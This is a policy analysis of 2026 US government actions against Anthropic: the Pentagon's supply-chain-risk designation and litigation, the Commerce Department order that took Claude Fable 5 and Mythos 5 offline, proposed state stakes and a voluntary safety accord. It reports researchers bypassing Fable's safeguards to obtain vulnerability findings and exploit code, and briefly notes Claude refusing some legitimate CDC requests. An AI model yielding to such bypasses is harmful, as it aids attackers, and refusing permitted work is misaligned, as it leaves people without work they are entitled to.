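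In his public announcement, Hegseth went much further than either law and told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, although its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. Most of the financial pressure therefore came from the risk of losing other customers, more than a hundred of which contacted the company with doubts about working with it.

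### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's case rests on democratic authority. Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may do, but they don't elect Anthropic's leaders. If every supplier could add its own limits, commanders would have to follow the rules of each company whose software they used, as well as the law. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If his account is accurate, this was a serious problem, because soldiers in combat cannot wait for a company to approve an exception.

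Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. Still, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of a critical system may criticise the government or decline its business, but creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

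Anthropic's case is partly about safety. Its managers thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and a manufacturer may know better than its customer where a product is likely to fail. They also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, American agencies can already buy some location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records on millions of people. The Pentagon could therefore keep a promise to obey the law and still do things that many people would call mass surveillance.

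Anthropic also claimed that, like any supplier, it was free to choose what it sold and on what terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic argued that the government did not just choose a different product but retaliated against it for criticising official policy.

The two sides disagreed less about which uses of AI to rule out than about who should decide. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. If he was right, Anthropic's terms did little to restrict what the Pentagon wanted to do at the time, and the law already banned some of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. Neither gave way, because the Pentagon did not want a company to limit its future choices, while Anthropic did not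 want to depend on future officials or laws.

The government has a better claim than a company to decide how the armed forces behave, but that does not entitle it to any particular company's product. Congress passed the Defense Production Act for cases in which the country's needs should override a supplier's wishes. Hegseth instead used a designation meant for saboteurs, so he did not have to show that the act covered his demand.

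### Two courts, two answers

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about Anthropic interfering with its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026) reported that Michael said the ban still stood. Lin's case did not cover the designation under the 2018 law.

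On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had not given it a proper chance to respond first. She rejected a claim that Trump's order had breached the separation of powers, and stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The government's only detailed justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after the public announcements. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But the company had given undisputed evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it. Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they had kept negotiating after the designation and later discussed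 working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model that is good at finding security flaws in software.

The appeals court in Washington gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgement. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The judges considered the financial risk to one company less serious than judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

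The court upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude, in the sense of the 2018 law, by training the model not to perform certain tasks (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but held that its motive did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

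The different definitions explain much of the split between the courts. Katsas read the 2018 law as requiring only that the Pentagon reasonably fear Anthropic would train a later version to refuse a task, so Lin's evidence that Anthropic could not sabotage an installed model matters less under that law. The fear had some basis, because in 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though nobody suggested malice and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution, since the majority in Washington rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

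Under Katsas's reading, the Pentagon could threaten any frontier AI company with the same designation, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. In its 13 October request for a rehearing, Anthropic similarly argued that the majority had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

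On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. News outlets had reported no decision by early December. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but the September ruling does not bar other agencies from using it.

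Michael repeated on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would be much broader limits than the two restrictions in the court record.

### Obedience instead of a monopoly

Bostrom expected governments to act once they believed that a project was close to superintelligence. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic's restrictions for about two years and had recorded no supply-chain risk before 2 March 2026. Officials changed their position after Hegseth adopted a new contracting policy and Anthropic publicly refused to follow it, not because of a scientist's warning or a sudden advance in Claude's abilities. The dispute is therefore little evidence about what officials would do if they thought AGI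 was near.

The dispute is better evidence about motive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Trump called it an "out-of-control" company. Anthropic could not defeat or replace the state and could only withhold permission to use its product, but officials still treated this as a challenge to their authority. A company that could do much more would presumably alarm them sooner, which supports the idea that governments might turn on a domestic AI developer well before it became stronger than they were.

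However, officials wanted access to Claude on their own terms, not exclusive control over its development. Hegseth's two threats both make sense as ways to make it harder for Anthropic to refuse. They still seem to contradict each other, because using the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. Lin saw this as a reason to doubt that Hegseth feared sabotage. Neither threat would have given the government shares in Anthropic or control of the company's research.

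Excluding Anthropic mostly moved the government further from a monopoly. The Pentagon gave up its influence as a customer and came to depend more on its remaining suppliers. Anthropic continued to develop models and raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul. The government still needed the company. The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, Freedom Bunker reports, citing CNBC. News reports in April indicated that the NSA had begun to use Mythos.

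Hegseth's boycott could have stopped Anthropic from training new models. Anthropic gets much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud services to the military, and it could have lost access to their computers if they had followed his announcement literally. A decision about military purchasing would then have come close to banning a private developer. But other companies would have taken over Anthropic's customers, and the government would have had to shut down every competitor to get a monopoly. Lin found that the 2010 law gave Hegseth no power to impose such a boycott.

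The exclusion may still have given the government more control over Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If other companies accept any lawful use of their models because they fear exclusion too, the government can set the terms of military AI without owning a developer. That would be a limited form of soft nationalisation, since the companies would still decide which models to train and when to release them. The government interfered more directly with those decisions in June 2026, when it restricted access to one of Anthropic's models.

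## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The department lifted the order 18 days later. This was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline, as Stan reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

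### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems.

The government already had a good idea of what such models could do. In the spring Anthropic had given an earlier version of Mythos to about 40 organisations, and the NSA was one of them, according to a source in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Anthropic also says the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

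The order came after officials learned that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, had found a way round those safeguards. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). He did not explain why the restriction was needed. Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 p.m. Washington time and had disabled both models by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Its older models stayed available.

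### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could endanger national security. The department usually publishes lists of what needs a licence, but it can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and without public consultation. It had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers.

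The letter to Anthropic rested on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department temporarily control emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

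The order also applied inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, a release to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so their use of Fable inside the country did not require a licence. But on Lutnick's reading, if a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa had asked Fable to check a program, Anthropic would have needed the same licence as if it had sent the model to Canada.

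The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could be sure of complying only by shutting out Americans too. Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models*. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it could have shut some researchers out of models they had helped to build.

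### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The legal basis for the order was doubtful, because a person who uses Fable over the internet receives the model's answers but not its weights. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

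Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the model with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But that danger would be a better reason to limit suspicious bulk use than to bar every foreigner, including those who use the model for routine work.

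The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers another theory, that some of the answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop or use cyberweapons. This would avoid the problem that users never receive the weights, but it would cover only those answers. The department would still have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep them from foreign users.

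The military intelligence provision also fits the order badly, because it covers a short list of countries and Lutnick applied it to the whole world. Mayer Brown found no precedent for that. A software company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, but Anthropic had obeyed them long before any judge could consider that argument.

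### What the bypass showed

The government and Anthropic agreed that somebody had found a way round Fable's safeguards but disagreed about how much it mattered. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyberweapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when it refused. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

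On the day of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It argued that no developer could make a model's safeguards perfect, and that recalling every model with a flaw this small would essentially stop all frontier releases. It still supported giving the government the power to block unsafe models, as long as a law set out a fair process based on technical facts.

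Anthropic gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had used the method to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned the code. The company then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code.

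If those tests are right, keeping foreigners from using Fable denied China almost nothing. The tests are Anthropic's own, however, and the company badly wanted its product back. But Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's testing centre, which Kessler named as the body that makes such assessments, examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own experts did not share the alarm that led to the order.

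An official deciding on 12 June would not have had these results. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Dilyn Loveless sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical dispute later, since nobody can take back a capability once a foreign user has it. That is a good reason for a short suspension, but it does not explain why the department shut out Canadians and left Americans free to use the same bypass.

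### Who lost access

When Anthropic disabled Mythos 5, US government agencies lost access too. According to Defense One (2026), the administration had been discussing giving its main civilian cyberdefence agency full access to Mythos, and the shutdown was likely to complicate such plans. Some agencies were among the first users to regain access, along with major American companies, under the department's decision of 26 June, as Reddie reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

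Some organisations, including American security firms, kept the earlier version of Mythos throughout, while a European agency lost access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The NSA could legally have kept that version too, since it is not a foreign person, but it is not publicly known whether it did.

The shutdown showed US allies how much they depended on Washington. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament,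 wanted the European Union to work with countries such as Canada, Australia and Britain. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to the most advanced models, the Grenada Chronicle reported, though they disclosed few details. The scheme might reassure allies about the next order, but it would also formalise the American government's power to choose who gets access.

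In the short term, the allies had few alternatives. Mistral, the French company that many Europeans hoped would provide one, was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $23.2 billion, about a fortieth of Anthropic's at the time. Over time, though, each use of this power gives foreign customers another reason to buy elsewhere, as American companies warned during the dispute over encryption exports. A government that wants the world to depend on American AI can therefore use this power only occasionally.

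### The terms on which access returned

The department restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the public version with more safeguards, stayed offline for another four days.

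On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses. It offered staff and computing power for joint research and agreed to work on a voluntary industry standard. Some of this work continued almost two years of testing with the government. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). The law did not require developers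 to get approval before releasing a model, but Lutnick had made approval necessary for this one.

### Voluntary rules with a threat behind them

OpenAI soon faced a similar demand without a formal order. In late June the White House asked it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

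Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capabilities, what would make him lift the order and whether other developers would get such letters. They also asked whether he had held the consultation that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technologies. Kessler told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that an "is informed" letter did not need such a review.

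In mid-July the government still had no binding general rule on model releases. Kessler described the current framework as an executive order of 2 June, issued ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order directs agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and agree on which partners should get it early. It also set an August deadline for a formal process to assess what models can do in cyberattacks. Kessler expected more rules to follow. Mayer Brown describes one option, in which the department would define technical thresholds and put every model above them on a control list. Developers would then at least know in advance what would make a model subject to controls.

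Kessler was asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate, and he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Companies that saw a competitor lose its best product for 18 days may not regard the 30-day review as optional. This moves the industry a little towards soft nationalisation, because officials can influence when a model comes out and who gets it first, although they do not choose what the companies train.

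### A recall, a trade control or a first step towards monopoly

A government might begin by switching off a dangerous product whether it wants to repair it, keep it from foreigners or develop it alone, but its next steps should differ depending on which of these it wants.

| | Safety recall | Trade control | First step towards monopoly | The June order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may not use the model | Everyone | Some or all foreigners | Everyone except the state and bodies it authorises | Foreigners by order, everyone in practice |
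| What ends the restriction | A repair | A licence, or less risk that an adversary gets the model | Nothing the company can offer while it stays independent | A new safeguard and promises to cooperate |
| Competitors with similar models | Face the same test | Face the same restrictions | Must stop too | OpenAI received a request |
| Private training of new models | Continues | Continues, perhaps without foreign staff | Ends | Continued |

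The order was legally a trade control, but the way it ended looks more like a safety recall. Once Anthropic had dealt with the bypass, the department restored access to Fable worldwide, including for users in countries it had just treated as a risk. The most likely explanation is that officials wanted a recall but had no law that authorized one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggested that the department might be limited to one-off private directives unless the government accepted broader safety rules for AI, which the administration had been reluctant to do.

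Retaliation may also have played a part. Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' comparable models. That looks suspicious after the earlier quarrel over military uses. But if the aim was to cripple Anthropic, the department probably would not have let the company recover its best product in less than three weeks.

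The evidence for a first step towards monopoly is weaker. The government came closest between 26 and 30 June, when it decided who could use Mythos 5 and nobody else could use either model. Even then, the approved users included private companies, and Anthropic had already chosen for its own reasons to keep Mythos 5 from the public. The government did not take the weights, claim ownership or forbid training. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic put an improved Fable 5.1 on general sale on 1 September and again limited the matching Mythos model to vetted partners. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

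The order is also weak evidence of how officials would react if they believed superintelligence was near. Officials said they feared that foreign military intelligence services would misuse a product already on sale. Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration to push the government towards an AGI project. Here, a demonstration frightened officials into shutting down a product, but they then gave it back to its maker.

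The order is stronger as evidence of capacity. The shutdown came less than seven hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, and the failure to contain encryption software in the 1990s supports that. But a model that customers reach over the internet has such a chokepoint in the servers that run it.

This capacity still depended on Anthropic's obedience. Officials did not enter a data centre or disconnect a computer, and a company strong enough to ignore the government could have left the model running. The order also did little to stop Anthropic from using the models itself, because American researchers could carry on. It did bar foreign employees, which could slow a laboratory that relies on them, and Rozenshtein warned that it might exclude some of the people needed to repair the safeguards. The leading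 project in Bostrom's example would need no customers while it improved itself, so an order like Lutnick's would stop its sales but not its most dangerous work, unless the government also took control of the computers.

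## State shareholdings, the White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In June 2026, the same month the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline, President Trump confirmed that his administration was discussing a public stake in AI companies. On 29 September he signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies, and five days later he announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by the director of national intelligence. These measures could be early steps towards government control over what companies train, though none of them gives the government that power.

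### From Intel to OpenAI

The US government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel before it considered stakes in AI developers. In August 2025 it acquired about 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded the company but not yet paid. It has also taken stakes in IBM and in quantum-computing and mineral companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*.

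The Intel deal gave the government little say in the company. The government has no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant, a right to buy another 5 per cent of Intel later at a fixed price, but it can use this only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. Officials cannot forbid Intel to sell that business, but the warrant makes a sale less attractive to the other shareholders.

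A single share gave the government much more power over US Steel. In June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, the government obtained a "golden share", which carries no claim on profits but lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or shifting production abroad. A government that wanted to control an AI company could similarly negotiate for a veto over training runs or releases without buying a large stake.

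OpenAI has offered the government a share of its wealth instead. Sam Altman first suggested the idea to the administration in 2025, according to Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Trump told reporters in June that under some of the ideas "the American public essentially becomes a partner".

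On 2 July, Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI wanted each leading American AI company to put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, or roughly $125 for each American. The talks were at an early stage, it was unclear whether other companies supported the plan, and it might have needed an act of Congress.

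The public might also wait years for any income. OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026, Asianet Newsable reports, so it had no profits to distribute. The fund could raise money by selling shares, but the public would then own less of the company.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company, as Adam Thierer notes in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the shares carried votes, half would usually be enough to control a company whose other owners were numerous and divided. Sanders and Altman discussed a public fund when they met in June, but their proposals would affect who controls AI development in very different ways.

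### A small stake and a controlling one

Government shareholdings can differ greatly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI company has one billion shares worth $1,000 each, or $1 trillion in total. In one case the government holds 50 million shares without votes, and in the other it holds 510 million shares with one vote each.

| | 5 per cent, non-voting | 51 per cent, voting |
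|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake | $50 billion | $510 billion |
| Government's part of a $10 billion dividend | $500 million | $5.1 billion |
| Choice of directors | No say | Can elect them |
| Sale of the company | No say | Can block it |
| Release of a new model | No say | Can replace directors who refuse to delay it |

Suppose an AI company is about to release a model that officials consider dangerous. If the government held a small stake, it could complain or sell its shares, but it would have to use its regulatory powers to stop the release. If it held a controlling stake, it could install directors who would dismiss the chief executive if necessary. It still could not treat the company as a government department, because the other shareholders could sue if it ran the company at their expense.

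An owner of most of a company's shares can still have a minority of the votes. Some technology companies, including Google's parent and Meta, give their founders shares with extra votes. If the founders in this example held 200 million shares with ten votes each, and every other share had one vote, the government's 510 million votes would be 18 per cent of the total.

A small shareholder would also learn little about the technology. Investors in a listed company receive its accounts, but they have no right to test an unreleased model or inspect its weights. The government already learns more from the voluntary testing it arranged with Anthropic and other developers than it would from a 5 per cent stake.

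A stake could even make the government less willing to use its powers. In the example, a safety rule that reduced the company's value by a tenth would cost the public fund $5 billion. S. Yash Kalash raises this objection in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), warning that companies might give up a few per cent of their shares as political insurance against stricter regulation or a break-up. This may explain why OpenAI itself proposed the idea. In his 2025 proposal, Bostrom also treats shareholding as protection against seizure.

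Kalash would put the shares in a separate fund, outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The fund would have limited voting rights or none, and the companies would get no exemption from competition or liability law and no promise of a bailout. These precautions would reduce the conflict of interest, but ministers would still know that a strict rule would lower the fund's value.

### The public argument over nationalisation

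Technology executives were openly discussing nationalisation by March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells software to the American military and intelligence agencies. He told a technology summit that if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the military, the result would be "the nationalization of our technology", Futurism reported. Elon Musk called this a good point.

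Karp's prediction depends less on technology than Bostrom's does. A government could nationalise AI companies because voters were angry about lost jobs, even if nobody in office expected superintelligence. There is some evidence of public anger. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community, though people who want stricter rules do not necessarily want the government to own the companies. Karp's warning also suits his business, since Palantir already does the military work he wants other companies to accept.

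Altman said it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Kevin Roose, co-host of the technology podcast *Hard Fork*, feared that the Anthropic dispute was "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalisation. The dispute resembled nationalisation only in part, because the Pentagon never tried to take over the company.

Thierer argues against both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalisation. He uses the second term for equity stakes and profit-sharing, which need not give the state control over a company's main decisions. He thinks both rest on the mistaken belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. Competition helps people discover which technical approaches and business models work, whereas a government with a stake in the industry would have to choose which companies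 and methods to support. He also fears for free speech, and would prefer broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

This is a strong argument against a state monopoly, which would have no competitors to reveal its mistakes. It is weaker against a passive 5 per cent stake in every leading company, because the fund would have no reason to favour one method over another. Thierer could reply that no stake stays passive for long. The Intel deal partly supports this, because the government used the warrant to discourage a particular business decision, although the deal otherwise limits the government's influence.

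Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to seize the AI companies without compensation. His essay *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), published the day before November's congressional elections, describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few rich men and calls its ownership "a sovereignty question". He criticizes Anthropic for promoting a bill that, on his reading, would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

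Ackerman thinks the owners of the AI companies have too much power, and he doubts that anyone can control the technology. These are two of the fears that could lead a government to intervene. A government that owned the companies might be more willing than investors to slow the work down, or it might speed it up to beat China.

Ackerman's legal method is also weak. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, which does not transfer ownership of a company. Seizing the shares without payment would conflict with the Fifth Amendment. When a reader told him that France paid heavily for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s, he said he had not known this but still thought AI companies should get nothing. His essay is better evidence of how far some on the American left would like to go than of what a government could do under present law.

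### What the accord commits companies to

The companies kept their independence when they signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* with Trump on 29 September. The chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI signed it, as did Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

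Each company promised four layers of checks:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It looks especially at cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and it must ensure that its models do not break into other people's systems.
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problem.
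3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff and the auditors, and make sure that the company corrects what they find.

If the auditor found that a model could evade the company's monitoring, for example, the board committee would have to make sure the fault was fixed, but the accord gives no official the power to delay the model in the meantime. The auditor also assesses whether the company's controls work as intended, so if the company has set itself an easy standard, its controls can pass the audit and still let a dangerous model through.

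Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. It is not a law, and it does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards themselves. A company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment, and perhaps the president's anger, but officials could not take it to court for breaching the accord.

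Other laws might allow some enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive the public, and it has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. It could try to use it against an AI company that falsely claimed to have an independent audit. This would punish the false claim rather than the missing audit, so a company could avoid punishment by admitting that it had stopped the audits.

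Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord still allows for stricter rules later, as the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). If Congress did so, it could require audits that the companies had already organised. The accord might also make a law seem less urgent, which would suit companies that wanted to avoid one.

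### What the government means by superintelligence

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their official communications as far as the law allowed. The order says that today's best systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. But it defines "Super Intelligence" as the same technologies that the law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. A simple program that sorts benefit claims could therefore count as "Super Intelligence", although it has nothing in common with the system Bostrom described.

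The new name is weak evidence that officials believe superintelligence is near. Hindustan Times describes the name as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI, which many Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. A government that had concluded that a company was about to build something more powerful than the state would have little reason to publicize this with an appealing name. The order also directed officials to propose a federal definition within 60 days, so the government adopted the term before settling on a lasting definition.

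### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It is a task force that coordinates federal policy and advises the president, and it does not build AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator.

Clayton has three vice chairs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, and Emil Michael is the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and still calls the company a supply-chain risk. The third is Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The vice president and the defence and treasury secretaries are also members. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton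 as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) reports that David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice advise from outside the government.

The force's charter requires it to plan for threats that AI makes possible while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Regulatory capture here means companies shaping the rules for their own benefit. The force will study dangers to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water supplies. It will also consider whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a duty would make part of what Anthropic promised in June legally binding and extend it to Anthropic's competitors.

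The choice of Clayton seems to fit Bostrom's forecast that intelligence agencies would take an interest in AI once they believed a breakthrough might be near. Clayton oversees agencies that could watch foreign projects and help protect American ones, but his office coordinates those agencies and has no authority to give orders to AI companies. He also expects oversight to develop through dialogue, and he points to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Financial regulators can be strict, but they leave banks and stockbrokers in private hands.

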